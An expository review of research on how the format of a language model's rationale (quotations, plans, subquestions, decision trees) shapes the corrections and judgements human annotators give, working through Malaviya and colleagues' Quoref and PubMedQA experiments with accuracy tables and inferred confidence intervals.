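# How the Format of a Model's Rationale Affects Human Feedback on Its Answers

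## Why annotators are shown a rationale, and what they are asked to give

Developers of language models pay annotators to judge the models' answers. They use the judgements to correct individual answers and to train later versions of the model. Annotators often also see a rationale, which is text the model gives to support its answer. It may be quotations, a list of smaller questions, a plan, or ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The format of the rationale may affect which mistakes annotators notice and how useful their comments are.

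*What if you said that differently?* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a passage about Eshmun, the Phoenician god of healing, as its worked example. The goddess Astarte sees the young Eshmun hunting and pursues him until he wounds himself with an axe and dies. Then "The grieving goddess revived Eshmun and transported him to the heavens". The passage later mentions groves of Asclepius. The question asks who revived Eshmun, and the right answer is Astarte, but a model might answer "Asclepius".

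Someone who sees only that one word can mark it wrong and, after reading the passage, write in the right name. They cannot tell the model where it went astray, because the answer gives no hint of it. Now suppose that the model puts two steps under its answer:

1. "The grieving goddess revived Eshmun": a deity brought him back to life.
2. The deity is Asclepius, whose groves the passage mentions.

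The reader can now point out that step 1 is correct and that step 2 is the mistake, since "the grieving goddess" refers back to Astarte, two sentences earlier. If the model had never found the sentence about the revival, it might have given the same answer, but the right comment would have been to go back and look for that sentence. Malaviya and colleagues distinguish supporting text that contains something false from supporting text that lacks something the answer needs.

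A rationale is any text that a model shows in support of its answer, whether or not the text records how the model reached that answer. The format of a rationale is how it is organised and displayed, as distinct from its content. For example, the two steps above could also appear as two small questions with their answers, or as a tree of yes/no questions. Malaviya and colleagues compare five formats. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) similarly distinguish a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer, from a reasoning representation, the form in which a user sees that text.

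An annotator judges or corrects a model's output, and is often a crowd worker paid by the hour. Malaviya and colleagues hired theirs through Prolific, an online recruitment service, at $15 an hour. They required fluent English and a bachelor's degree, and for medical questions they hired only people who worked in healthcare. These annotators could see nothing of the model except the text on the screen.

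An annotator who knows the right answer may have no reason to read the rationale if only a single question matters. But pointing out a mistake in the rationale, such as attaching a description to the wrong person, might carry over to other passages, while supplying the name "Astarte" corrects only one answer about one myth. Many annotators also do not know the answer in advance and have to use the rationale to decide whether to believe the model.

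### Four kinds of feedback

The least an annotator can give is a verdict of right or wrong, or a grade. In *HelpSteer3*, a dataset of human comments on model responses, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had every comment open with a grade on a five-point scale from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. They point out that a low mark for factual correctness on a response of several thousand words does not show where the mistake is. Grades are also hard to keep consistent. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that a person who rates one item in isolation has nothing to compare it with.

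Feedback is more specific when the annotator locates the error, which in the Eshmun case takes two words, "step 2". For longer answers without numbered steps, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had annotators highlight the stretches of text they liked or disliked and tick reasons from a list. Translation has an older version of this practice. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard under which professional translators mark each faulty stretch with the type and severity of the error. Finer marking makes it easier to work out which part of the output is at fault but, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, it is also more tedious.

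A correction also specifies what should change. Annotators can write it out or make it by editing the text. Malaviya and colleagues asked for written corrections in four parts: the step with the error, the type of error, a description, and a suggested repair. In one example, the question was about the first name of the person whose son was a bachelor diplomat, but the rationale ended after identifying the son, Charles. The annotator pointed to step 1, explained that the question was about the parent, and suggested checking the preceding sentences to find out whose son Charles was.

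In an edited correction, the annotator changes the text itself, sometimes by only a word. Wang and colleagues had one group write comments and another rewrite the responses to match. Some of the early editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes a procedure in which each critique names one specific problem and comes with a refined answer. The instructions ruled out remarks such as "This answer could be better".

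A preference is a relative judgement, in which the annotator sees two answers and picks the better one. It carries about as little detail as a verdict. Suppose the second answer to the Eshmun question is "The passage does not say". Both answers are wrong, and an annotator may well prefer the second because it at least asserts nothing false about Asclepius, but the label would not record that reason. Seeing two answers does give the annotator a point of reference. Kaufmann and colleagues consider comparisons easier to give than ratings and less prone to inconsistency, though each label carries little information. CH-Wang and colleagues add that the choice can still be hard, because one answer rarely beats the other in every respect.

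Preferences are nevertheless the usual training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure. Developers collect preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Corrections can also supply preferences, since a corrected answer can be paired with the original and presumed better. CH-Wang and colleagues build pairs this way, though they concede that a revised text is not necessarily better.

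### Faithful to the source, faithful to the model

The literature uses the word "faithful" for two different things a rationale might be supposed to be true to, so it helps to ask which one is meant before anyone corrects the rationale.

A rationale is faithful to the source if it reports the source text correctly. Malaviya and colleagues had annotators rate each rationale as accurate, a bit inaccurate or very inaccurate. The second step about Asclepius is unfaithful, because the passage doesn't mention him reviving anyone. They also asked separately about sufficiency, meaning whether a reader could answer the question from the rationale alone. A sufficient rationale can still contain inaccuracies.

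A rationale is faithful to the model if it reflects what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people.

A rationale can have the first kind of faithfulness and lack the second. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given a document stating that it is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The citation is true to the source. But the model may have already learned the answer in training and picked the document only because it agreed, in which case the citation misstates where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The output is identical whether or not it happens.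 Their definition of a faithful citation therefore requires that the document support the statement and that it influenced the model in producing it.

Reading the output cannot settle the matter, so researchers change the input. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) give an example in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. A model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into an unrelated plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still there. The model can hardly have chosen its citation by reading the evidence.

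Reasoning steps raise the same doubt as citations. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), a written derivation can be a valid path to the answer without being the path the model took. All tests of this are indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rest on different assumptions and can disagree. An annotator who has the passage can check whether a rationale is faithful to the source, but can't tell from reading, however careful, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

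### When a correction can reach the answer

In the earlier Asclepius example, an annotator could rewrite step 2 so that it names Astarte. Whether this helps depends on how the system produces its answer.

Malaviya and colleagues use a two-stage system. The model first writes a rationale from the passage, then answers the question using the rationale but not the passage. Unless the model learned the myth in training, it can get the name only from the corrected step, so its answer will probably change to "Astarte". If the model instead chose "Asclepius" first and wrote the two steps afterwards, the annotator's correction improves the rationale without fixing the cause of the error.

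A model may settle on an answer early and still abandon it when given a different argument. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) therefore tests separately whether the model needed its reasoning, by deleting it, and whether the model follows its reasoning, by substituting incorrect reasoning. The answer may also depend on some steps more than others. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a test that measures each step's effect on the answer by altering numbers in the reasoning. Correcting a step that has no effect will not improve the answer. Some systems try to make the answer depend on the reasoning after the fact. In *Deep Interaction* (2026), the user corrects a faulty step and the model continues from the corrected text, though the inserted text may draw it away from the original question.

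Correcting a rationale can fix an answer only if the answer depends on the rationale, and even then it may not, because the answering model can have every fact it needs and still reason badly. The two-stage system also doesn't show why the first stage chose the sentences and drew the inferences it did. A correction that doesn't change the answer may still be useful as an example of a rationale that reports its source properly.

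### Where format can act

Format can make a difference in three places, and the first is what the annotator notices. If a format puts "Who is the grieving goddess?" on its own line, with "Asclepius" beneath it, the wrong link is easy to see. If a format quotes the sentence and inserts "[Asclepius]" after "goddess", the annotator may miss the same mistake. This is a guess, because a bracket in the middle of a quotation could equally well draw attention, and it would take an experiment to find out.

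Format also affects what the annotator can express. When steps are numbered, an annotator can cite the one they object to, and in a decision tree they can write "Q2-Yes" to identify a branch. A long paragraph has no such labels. A rationale that consists only of quotations shows no inferences, so an annotator who suspects a bad one can't identify it and can complain only about what the quotations leave out.

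The rationale's format also affects what the model can do with an annotator's comment. On a medical question about vitamin D, one annotator objected that the study had no control group. If the format allows free comment, the model can simply add this remark. Malaviya and colleagues observe that the remark fits less easily into a plan made of fixed operations, such as extracting sentences or identifying the person a phrase refers to.

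A format might help in one of these places and do harm in another, so "useful feedback" needs several measures. To study noticing, an experimenter has to know where the errors are and count how often annotators find them, how often they name the right step, and how often they report an error in a rationale that has none. Writing the comment takes time, which can also be measured. To measure how well the model uses the feedback, Malaviya and colleagues use edit accuracy, the share of revised rationales that incorporate the feedback, and final accuracy, the share of answers that are correct after the revision. A model can incorporate a comment and still answer wrongly if the comment was mistaken or incomplete. An annotator can raise final accuracy by including the right answer in the comment, so Malaviya and colleagues forbade this and excluded the cases where it happened anyway. For preferences,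 the measure is how often the annotator picks the better answer.

None of these measures records whether the annotator found the format easy or agreeable. Malaviya and colleagues measure ease separately, on a scale from very easy to very hard, and with good reason, because a comment may be easy to write when it contains little information. "Something is missing" takes a few seconds to write but doesn't specify what is missing. A neat plan may please a reader because it looks thorough, and a reader who mistakes thoroughness for correctness has less reason to check. The danger is over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong answer because the model or its rationale seems convincing. Lim and colleagues make the same argument about structured formats in general. They argue that visible organisation can increase trust without increasing checking, and can obscure the error the annotator is there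 to find.

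## Five rationale formats and the system that produces them

Malaviya and colleagues used the same language model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, for both stages of their system. The model first wrote a rationale from the passage and the question. It then started afresh and answered using only the question and the rationale.

Let X stand for the passage and question together, R for the rationale and Y for the answer. The probability that the system writes a given rationale and then a given answer is

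$$P(Y,R\mid X)=P(Y\mid R,X)\,P(R\mid X)$$

This much is true of any system that produces two texts in turn. But the answer stage never receives the passage, so Malaviya and colleagues treat Y as independent of X given R, and the formula becomes

$$P(Y,R\mid X)=P(Y\mid R)\,P(R\mid X)$$

They count the question as part of R here because the answer stage still needs it. In the Eshmun case, P(R|X) is the probability that a model given the passage writes, say, that the grieving goddess is Astarte. P(Y|R) is the probability that a model given only that sentence and the question answers "Astarte". Many different rationales could lead to the same answer, but in practice the researchers took one rationale per format and one answer to it. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, to zero.

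Both prompts also contained worked examples, usually three to five, as many as would fit within the model's limit of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers had prepared 100 examples by hand, and a keyword search picked the ones closest to each question.

They say an answer can be correct only if the rationale contains all the information in some set of excerpts sufficient to answer the question. They write this as I(X<sub>s</sub>) ⊆ I(R), where X<sub>s</sub> is the set of excerpts and R is the rationale. A wrong answer then means either that the rationale lacks some of this information or that the answer stage failed despite having all of it. This condition is slightly too strict, because an answer can also be correct through a lucky guess, and lucky guesses are common on yes/no questions.

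### What hiding the passage achieves

The independence assumption holds by construction as a description of the program, because if two different passages led to the same rationale for the same question, the answer stage would receive identical prompts. But P(Y|R) also depends on what the model learned in training, which doesn't appear in the formula, so the answer need not have come from the rationale. A model trained on text about the myth could answer "Astarte" even if the rationale never mentions her.

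The model may well have seen the paragraph behind the Eshmun question during training. The question comes from *Quoref* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a dataset built from Wikipedia paragraphs, and Wikipedia is standard training material for language models. Malaviya and colleagues took their medical questions from *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019), a dataset built from the abstracts of published articles. Jin and colleagues removed each abstract's conclusion, but a model may have seen the full abstract elsewhere.

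Changing the facts in a passage can show whether a model is answering from the passage or from memory. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier two-stage system by swapping names in the passages and reference answers, for example replacing Winston Churchill with Patti Smith. A model that relied on memory would still answer "Churchill" and be marked wrong. Scores on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, fell by only 3 to 4 points, and some of that drop may have come from swaps that broke the grammar. They concluded that their models relied mainly on the passage.

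It is unclear how far this carries over to gpt-3.5-turbo. Eisenstein and colleagues ran the test only on SQuAD, another set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and they had trained their models to answer from rationales, while gpt-3.5-turbo had only instructions and a few examples. Malaviya and colleagues report no equivalent test. They also don't give a score for answering without the passage or a rationale, which would be the simplest measure of the model's prior knowledge. Such a test could use the version of PubMedQA without abstracts that appears in *SEMA-RAG* (2026), though that paper uses it to test whether a system can find the evidence itself.

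The instructions for the answer stage also varied by format. Malaviya and colleagues told the model to rely on the rationale alone for annotated reports, subquestions and decision trees, but not for markup-and-mask or plans. For subquestions, they added that the answer could always be found in the rationale, "so make your best guess". Eisenstein and colleagues had found that their model often invented necessary information when the rationale lacked it, and an instruction to guess is unlikely to discourage that.

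The rationale stage has a different weakness. Because the model sees everything at this stage, it can settle on an answer and write it into the rationale, so that the answer stage only has to copy it. Something like this is nearly unavoidable for the Eshmun question, because the answer is a name that the rationale has to pass on. In their prompts for plans and decision trees, Malaviya and colleagues told the model not to answer the question directly, yet their sample tree ends with the statement that Astarte revived Eshmun. If an annotator replaced Astarte with another name in that last line, the answer would probably change too, whether or not the steps above it were sound.

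### The formats, worked through on one question

The prompt for markup-and-mask requests the most relevant one or two sentences of the passage, with unclear references resolved so that each sentence makes sense on its own. For the Eshmun question Malaviya and colleagues print a rationale that begins:

> "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun and transported him [Eshmun] to the heavens …"

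The brackets hold the model's additions, everything else is quotation, and the "mask" hides the rest of the passage. Eisenstein and colleagues invented this format and also used the Eshmun question as their opening example. Their model added brackets to the whole passage before it received the question, and only then selected an excerpt, so it couldn't choose a bracket to suit an answer. The version of Malaviya and colleagues lacks this safeguard, because the model has the question while it fills in the brackets.

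On Quoref, Eisenstein and colleagues' system exactly matched the reference answer on 51.9% of questions with bare excerpts and 68.2% with brackets added. A model that read the whole passage scored 80.4%. On SQuAD, where the model had fewer references to resolve, the score was 82.2% with or without brackets. Some of the remaining failures on Quoref came from missing brackets. For example, when asked who Fran's son was, the system quoted a sentence that called Fran the mother of Scrooge's nephew but did not add the nephew's name in brackets.

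An annotated report is a list of phrases from the passage, each with the conclusion that the model draws from it, and the researchers asked for no more than five. They compare it to the notes that readers write in the margins of books. Both entries for Eshmun are their own:

1. "They recount that Eshmun, a young man … his beauty." Conclusion: Astarte saw Eshmun in the woods.
2. "The grieving goddess revived Eshmun … heaven." Conclusion: Astarte was the grieving goddess.

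The conclusion in entry 2 doesn't follow from the phrase quoted beside it alone. The reader has to combine that phrase with entry 1, and the report doesn't state that step.

For a procedural rationale, the model writes a plan from four permitted operations:

- Extract-relevant-sentences copies the sentences that contain the necessary information.
- Disambiguate-question-entity works out what a phrase in the question refers to.
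- Disambiguate-plan-entity does the same for a phrase that has come up in the plan.
- Locate-entity poses a smaller question and finds the person or phrase that answers it.

The plan that Malaviya and colleagues print for Eshmun uses three operations. It extracts the sentences about the hunt and the revival. Locate-entity, applied to "who revived Eshmun", returns "The grieving goddess", and Disambiguate-plan-entity turns that phrase into "Astarte". The researchers cite two related methods from 2023, PEARL and plan-and-solve prompting, in which a model writes a plan before it carries out the task. The operations of Malaviya and colleagues suit questions about who or what someone is, but none of them compares two numbers, for instance.

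Subquestions break the original question into smaller ones with answers. The researchers again asked for at most five, and barred the model from repeating the original question as one of them. In their example, Q1 establishes that it was Astarte who saw Eshmun's beauty and set off the events that led to his death. Q4 is whether the passage connects that goddess with the one who revived him, and the answer is yes. They omit the two questions in between, which might run as follows (both are constructed):

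- Q2. How did Eshmun die? From a wound he gave himself with an axe.
- Q3. What happened to him afterwards? A grieving goddess revived him.

This format doesn't quote the passage, so the reader has to find the relevant sentence there to check an answer. Question decomposition has a longer history than the other formats. Malaviya and colleagues cite a dataset by Geva and others (2021) whose title contains the question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" To answer it, a person first has to work out when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared.

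A decision tree also consists of subquestions, up to five, but every one of them has a "yes" branch and a "no" branch, and the model writes out both. Malaviya and colleagues print Q1, Q4 and the outcomes of Q4. Here is the tree with their wording shortened and the gaps filled in:

```
Q1  Does the text mention a deity grieving for Eshmun?
    No  -> the text does not say who revived him   [constructed]
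    Yes -> Q2  Did that deity revive him?          [constructed]
        No  -> someone else revived him            [constructed]
        Yes -> Q3  Does an earlier sentence
                   mention the same deity?         [constructed]
            No  -> the deity remains unknown       [constructed]
            Yes -> Q4  Is the deity named?
                No  -> the text gives no name
                Yes -> Astarte revived Eshmun
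```

The researchers took the idea partly from fast-and-frugal trees, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions. Each yes/no question in such a tree can settle the decision, so a person may need to answer only one or two. They also drew on Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 prompting method in which a model explores several lines of reasoning. Printing the branches not taken makes the rationale longer, but it shows readers what the model would have concluded if it had answered one of the questions differently.

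Malaviya and colleagues classify the five formats by four properties:

| Format | Quotes the source | Exposes reasoning | Steps in sequence | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markup-and-mask | yes | no | no | no |
| Annotated report | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Procedural | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Subquestions | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Decision tree | no | yes | yes | yes |

The classification is a little coarse. Markup-and-mask counts as exposing no reasoning, yet "[Astarte]" is an inference, and one needed to answer the question. Plans count as having no free text, although Locate-entity involves a question in the model's own words. Subquestions and decision trees have identical entries because the four properties don't capture the branching that distinguishes them.

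The pattern of entries also limits what a comparison can establish. In these entries, annotated reports differ from plans only in free text and from subquestions only in quotation, so those two contrasts are fairly clean, although the prompts differ in other ways too. But every format that exposes reasoning also puts it in sequence, so if those formats do better than markup-and-mask, either property could be the reason.

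### Two sets of questions

Quoref tests whether a reader can tell that two expressions refer to the same thing. Dasigi and colleagues had crowd workers write questions that depended on recognizing this, and accepted a question only if an existing model failed to answer it. They examined a sample of 100 questions and judged that 78 required making this connection. About 40% of the paragraphs are film plots, which tend to have many characters that a reader could mix up. The researchers answered 400 of the questions and gave exactly the reference answer to 86.75% of them.

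Models can sometimes answer Quoref questions correctly by picking a prominent name, though. When the model BERT answered correctly, its answer was the first or the most frequently mentioned entity in the paragraph 51% of the time, compared with 12% when it was wrong. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) argues more generally that a high score on Quoref doesn't show that a model can follow references. A rationale format could therefore do well partly because it keeps the prominent names.

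PubMedQA's passages are harder to read, but its answers are easier to guess because the only options are "yes", "no" and "maybe". Each question is the title of a research article or is adapted from one, for example "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" The passage is the article's abstract without its conclusion. In this example, it reports that atrial fibrillation occurred after surgery in 16% of patients who took statins and 33% of those who did not, so the answer is yes.

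Jin and colleagues had two medical doctoral candidates label 1,000 such questions, with only one of them able to see the conclusion. The two discussed any question they disagreed on and dropped it if they still couldn't agree. The final labels are 55.2% "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe", so always answering "yes" would score 55.2%. A single person working without the conclusion scored 78.0%. In a sample of 200 questions, more than half required comparing groups of patients, and nearly all involved numbers.

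Malaviya and colleagues used all 1,000 labelled questions from PubMedQA and 2,418 questions from Quoref. Researchers still use PubMedQA to rank models, but *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) notes that the PubMedQA leaderboard uses a test set of 500 questions, so the leaderboard scores are not directly comparable with those below.

### Accuracy before anyone gives feedback

Before recruiting annotators, Malaviya and colleagues measured how often the system answered correctly with each format, and how often the model did when answering directly from the passage. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

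| Format | Quoref, exact match | Quoref, F1 | PubMedQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 70.31 | 79.65 | 69.30 |
| Decision tree | 68.61 | 77.09 | 46.70 |
| Procedural | 66.09 | 77.05 | 68.30 |
| Annotated report | 60.26 | 70.20 | 70.20 |
| Markup-and-mask | 57.44 | 68.10 | 62.20 |
| Subquestions | 54.26 | 63.05 | 68.90 |

The researchers describe the two-stage system as slightly worse than direct answering on Quoref and better on PubMedQA. This description is generous. On Quoref, the system scored less than 2 points below direct answering with decision trees, but 16 points below with subquestions. On PubMedQA, only the annotated report scored higher than direct answering, by nine questions in a thousand, which could easily be chance.

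The choice of format made a much larger difference than that, and which formats did well depended on the questions. Decision trees were the best format on Quoref and by far the worst on PubMedQA, where they scored 8.5 points below always answering "yes". Malaviya and colleagues don't explain this result. One possible explanation is that only one branch of the Eshmun tree ends in a name, which makes the answer easy to find, whereas a tree for a medical question may have "yes", "no" and "maybe" at the ends of different branches. The answer stage would then have to pick the right branch without the abstract, from a tree that the model was told not to resolve. This explanation fits one annotator's comment that the model had failed to take the correct route in a tree about vitamin D.

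Plans, by contrast, did surprisingly well on PubMedQA. Their operations look unsuitable for it, but they came within a point of direct answering, perhaps because the task mostly required extracting the right sentences. They also did well on Quoref, for which their operations seem well suited, with an F1 score practically equal to that of decision trees.

Some of these differences may have causes other than format. Markup-and-mask allowed one or two sentences while annotated reports allowed five phrases, and a Quoref answer often depends on facts scattered across the passage. The instructions at the answer stage also differed. A fairer test would hold the amount of information constant and vary only its arrangement, but the rationales would then no longer be what the model writes when asked for that format.

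The figures also describe a model available in 2023, since *Pachinko* (2023), the first version of the study, already has the same scores. Current models accept far longer prompts, and many produce a long reasoning trace before they answer, even when no one requests a rationale. Such a model could solve the problem first and then write a plan or tree to fit the result. It could also reason at length during the answer stage and recover from a poor rationale. Either behavior might shrink the gaps between formats, and the second would weaken the link between a corrected rationale and a corrected answer.

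The 2023 scores still matter for human feedback because they show that the system can get the same question right with one format and wrong with another. On Quoref, it must have answered at least 347 questions correctly with a decision tree and incorrectly with subquestions, since the two totals differ by that many. On PubMedQA, the reverse was true of at least 222 questions. Even two formats that each fail on 30% of questions may fail on different ones.

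The kinds of mistakes also differed between formats. When annotators examined rationales behind wrong answers, they found that annotated reports and subquestions most often contained enough information to answer the question. Markup-and-mask rationales most often lacked that information, but on Quoref they were also the most often rated faithful to the passage, at 58%. Someone who reviews markup-and-mask's bracketed quotations will therefore mostly point out missing information, while someone who reviews subquestions will more often have to dispute an inference.

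On the medical questions, the system answered wrongly 53% of the time with decision trees and 30% of the time with annotated reports. If a developer gave these formats to two different groups of annotators, any difference in their feedback could come from the errors they received. To avoid this, Malaviya and colleagues based their main comparison of corrections on questions that the system had answered wrongly with all five formats. The comparison therefore used the same questions for every format, though the rationales could still go wrong in different places.

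## Written corrections: the repair experiment

For their main experiment on corrections, Malaviya and colleagues used 98 Quoref questions and 111 PubMedQA questions that the system had answered wrongly with every rationale format. An annotator wrote a separate comment on each of the five rationales for a question, for a total of 490 comments for Quoref and 555 for PubMedQA. The researchers then had gpt-3.5-turbo rewrite each rationale according to its comment and answer the question again from the new rationale alone.

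The same annotator saw all five rationales for a question, in random order. This design is sensible because a careless annotator harms every format equally, and no format always comes last, when people are tired. But it also means the five comments on a question are hardly independent. An annotator who has just found the mistake in a plan will look for the same mistake in the decision tree, and will probably find it more easily than if the tree had come first.

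Annotators also knew from the start that the answers were wrong, because the screen showed the reference answer alongside the system's. The experiment therefore tests what happens when people who know the right answer try to steer the model towards it. It can't show whether a format helps people notice errors.

The annotators came from Prolific, where they needed at least 100 accepted submissions and an approval rate of at least 99%. The Quoref annotators lived in six English-speaking countries. The medical questions went to healthcare workers in thirteen mostly European countries, who may know the vocabulary of a medical abstract without any training in judging a study. The researchers don't say how many annotators took part, which matters because ten comments by one person are weaker evidence about annotators in general than ten comments by ten people.

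### What the annotators wrote

The researchers told annotators to imagine they were helping a student learn reading comprehension. Annotators first rated the rationale's sufficiency and its faithfulness to the passage, which was meant to get them thinking about what might be wrong. They then gave the error's location, its type, a description and a suggested repair. The types included insufficient information, irrelevant information and incorrect inferences. The description and the suggestion had to contain concrete details from the rationale, the question and the passage.

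The rule against stating the right answer is hard to follow when the answer is a name missing from the rationale. Even the paper's opening example seems to break the rule. The question is where in the body the highest number of bones is, and the passage says "Coming out on top are your hands and feet". The rationale counts 54 bones in the two hands and 52 in the two feet, and the system answers "hands". The suggested repair is that the rationale should first identify that hands and feet have the most bones. If the right answer is "hands and feet", as the passage implies, the suggestion states it.

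The bachelor diplomat in one question was Charles Spencer Cowper, the third son of Emily Lamb. The question was about his parent, so the answer is presumably "Emily". According to the comments, the model made the same mistake in all five formats, giving a rationale that dealt with the son instead. All five suggestions were in effect to find Charles's parent in the text, and three directed the model to the preceding sentences.

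The vitamin D question is the title of a pilot study by Bruns, Werner and Soyka (2016), *Is vitamin D insufficiency or deficiency related to the development of osteochondritis dissecans?* Osteochondritis dissecans is a joint disease in which a piece of bone and cartilage can come loose. Bruns and colleagues measured vitamin D3 in 23 patients who were about to have surgery for it. Eighteen had a distinct deficiency, two had an insufficient level, and three were at the bottom of the normal range. The abstract mentions no comparison group. Many people without the disease may have equally low levels, in which case the finding is little evidence about its cause. All five comments raise this objection and suggest considering a control group.

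Malaviya and colleagues print the comments on both questions, one of them shortened. Only the location and the type of error vary much:

| Format | Diplomat: location | Diplomat: type | Vitamin D: location | Vitamin D: type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markup-and-mask | Step 1 | insufficient information, incorrect inference | Step 1 | insufficient information |
| Annotated report | Step 1 | insufficient information, incorrect inference | Step 3 | incorrect inference |
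| Procedural | Step 1 | insufficient information | Step 1 | insufficient information |
| Subquestions | Q1 | incorrect inference | Q4 | insufficient information |
| Decision tree | Q2-Yes | incorrect inference | Q3-Yes | incorrect inference |

The error type changes from row to row, although the objection stays the same. Some of this variation may come from the format, since a subquestion that gives Charles as the parent contains a false statement, while a plan that extracts only the sentence about Charles omits information. Some of it may just come from an annotator choosing between two labels that both fit.

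In at least these two cases, the format changed where annotators put their objection but hardly changed the objection itself, as one would expect when one person comments on five versions in a row. The experiment therefore mainly tests how well the model can incorporate the same remark into five kinds of text. It is a weaker test of whether some formats lead people to make better remarks.

### From the comment to a new answer

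The model received the passage, the question, the old rationale and the comment when it revised a rationale. The prompt explained the four parts of the comment and required the new rationale to be faithful to the passage and sufficient on its own to answer the question. The model needed the passage to look up facts such as who Charles's mother was. It again answered the question without the passage.

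The researchers measured edit accuracy by reading each revised rationale themselves. They don't report how many people made these judgements or how often those people agreed. Final accuracy started at zero for every format because the system had failed on all of these questions.

| Format | Quoref: edit accuracy | Quoref: final accuracy | Quoref: seconds | PubMedQA: edit accuracy | PubMedQA: final accuracy | PubMedQA: seconds |
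|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markup-and-mask | 50.00 | 29.69 | 397.38 | 71.03 | 14.95 | 379.07 |
| Annotated report | 51.67 | 38.33 | 381.52 | 62.96 | 20.37 | 426.04 |
| Procedural | 57.89 | 38.60 | 359.75 | 55.77 | 8.65 | 434.24 |
| Subquestions | 49.21 | 36.51 | 375.45 | 59.05 | 14.29 | 425.14 |
| Decision tree | 56.25 | 37.50 | 397.56 | 69.52 | 17.14 | 494.42 |

Plans had the highest final accuracy on Quoref and the lowest on PubMedQA. Malaviya and colleagues conclude that on Quoref, formats that expose the model's reasoning are easier to repair and strict operations work fairly well. On PubMedQA, they find that formats with more free text work best, which they attribute to nuances in medical inferences that a strict format can't easily express.

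The two printed examples make this plausible. A Quoref correction usually replaces one person with another, and a plan has an operation for that. The model could repair the diplomat plan by adding a Locate-entity operation for "who is Charles's parent", with the result "Emily Lamb". No operation matches the remark about the missing control group.

The edit accuracies only partly support this explanation. If plans can't incorporate medical comments, their edit accuracy should be much lower on PubMedQA than on Quoref, but the two were nearly the same (55.77 and 57.89). Plans ranked first on Quoref and last on PubMedQA because the other four formats had edit accuracies 10 to 21 points higher on PubMedQA. The format with the highest edit accuracy on PubMedQA was markup-and-mask, which has no free text.

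Most of the plans' shortfall seems to arise after the edit. On PubMedQA, annotated reports produced about one right answer for every three incorporated comments. At that rate, plans would have reached a final accuracy of about 18%, but they reached 8.65%. So even when the model incorporated a comment into the plan, it seldom made good use of it when answering. Perhaps the comment changed one step but had no effect on the others. Malaviya and colleagues don't break their results down this way.

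### How many answers the percentages stand for

The paper gives percentages but not how many cases were left after the researchers removed those in which a comment gave away the answer. Most of these counts can be inferred, because few fractions round to the printed percentages. For example, the 29.69% for markup-and-mask on Quoref must be 19 of 64 if the total is at most 98. The counts below are inferred in this way. Two of the totals are less certain, since 24 of 64 could also be 18 of 48, 30 of 80 or 36 of 96, and 22 of 108 could be 11 of 54. The table also gives rough 95% intervals, calculated from these counts, for the accuracy each format would have over many more questions of the same kind.

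| Format | Quoref: right answers (inferred) | Quoref: 95% interval | PubMedQA: right answers (inferred) | PubMedQA: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markup-and-mask | 19 of 64 | 20–42% | 16 of 107 | 9–23% |
| Annotated report | 23 of 60 | 27–51% | 22 of 108 | 14–29% |
| Procedural | 22 of 57 | 27–52% | 9 of 104 | 5–16% |
| Subquestions | 23 of 63 | 26–49% | 15 of 105 | 9–22% |
| Decision tree | 24 of 64 | 27–50% | 18 of 105 | 11–25% |

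By these counts, 182 of the 490 Quoref comments dropped out, but only 26 of the 555 medical ones. If leaks were the only reason, annotators gave the answer away in more than a third of their Quoref comments. That is believable when the answer is a name and the annotator has to explain whom the rationale overlooked. Losing these comments leaves each format with a somewhat different set of questions, which partly undoes the advantage of starting from the same ones. Questions with a simple fix may also be overrepresented among the comments that leak the answer.

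The evidence for a difference between formats on Quoref is weak. Plans beat markup-and-mask by 9 points, or about five answers, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 points in favour of markup-and-mask to 26 points in favour of plans. The other four formats are within about two points of each other. The evidence is stronger on PubMedQA, where annotated reports beat plans by 12 points, with an interval from 2 to 21. These intervals treat the two formats as if they were tested on separate sets of questions. Matching the results question by question could be more precise, but it would require the individual outcomes.

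Plans did about as well as most other formats on Quoref and probably worse than annotated reports on the medical questions in PubMedQA, but one firm contrast is not enough to show a reversal between the datasets. Plans and annotated reports were less than a point apart on Quoref and 12 points apart on PubMedQA. The gap therefore changed by about 12 points, but the interval for that change runs from −8 to 32, so the change could be zero.

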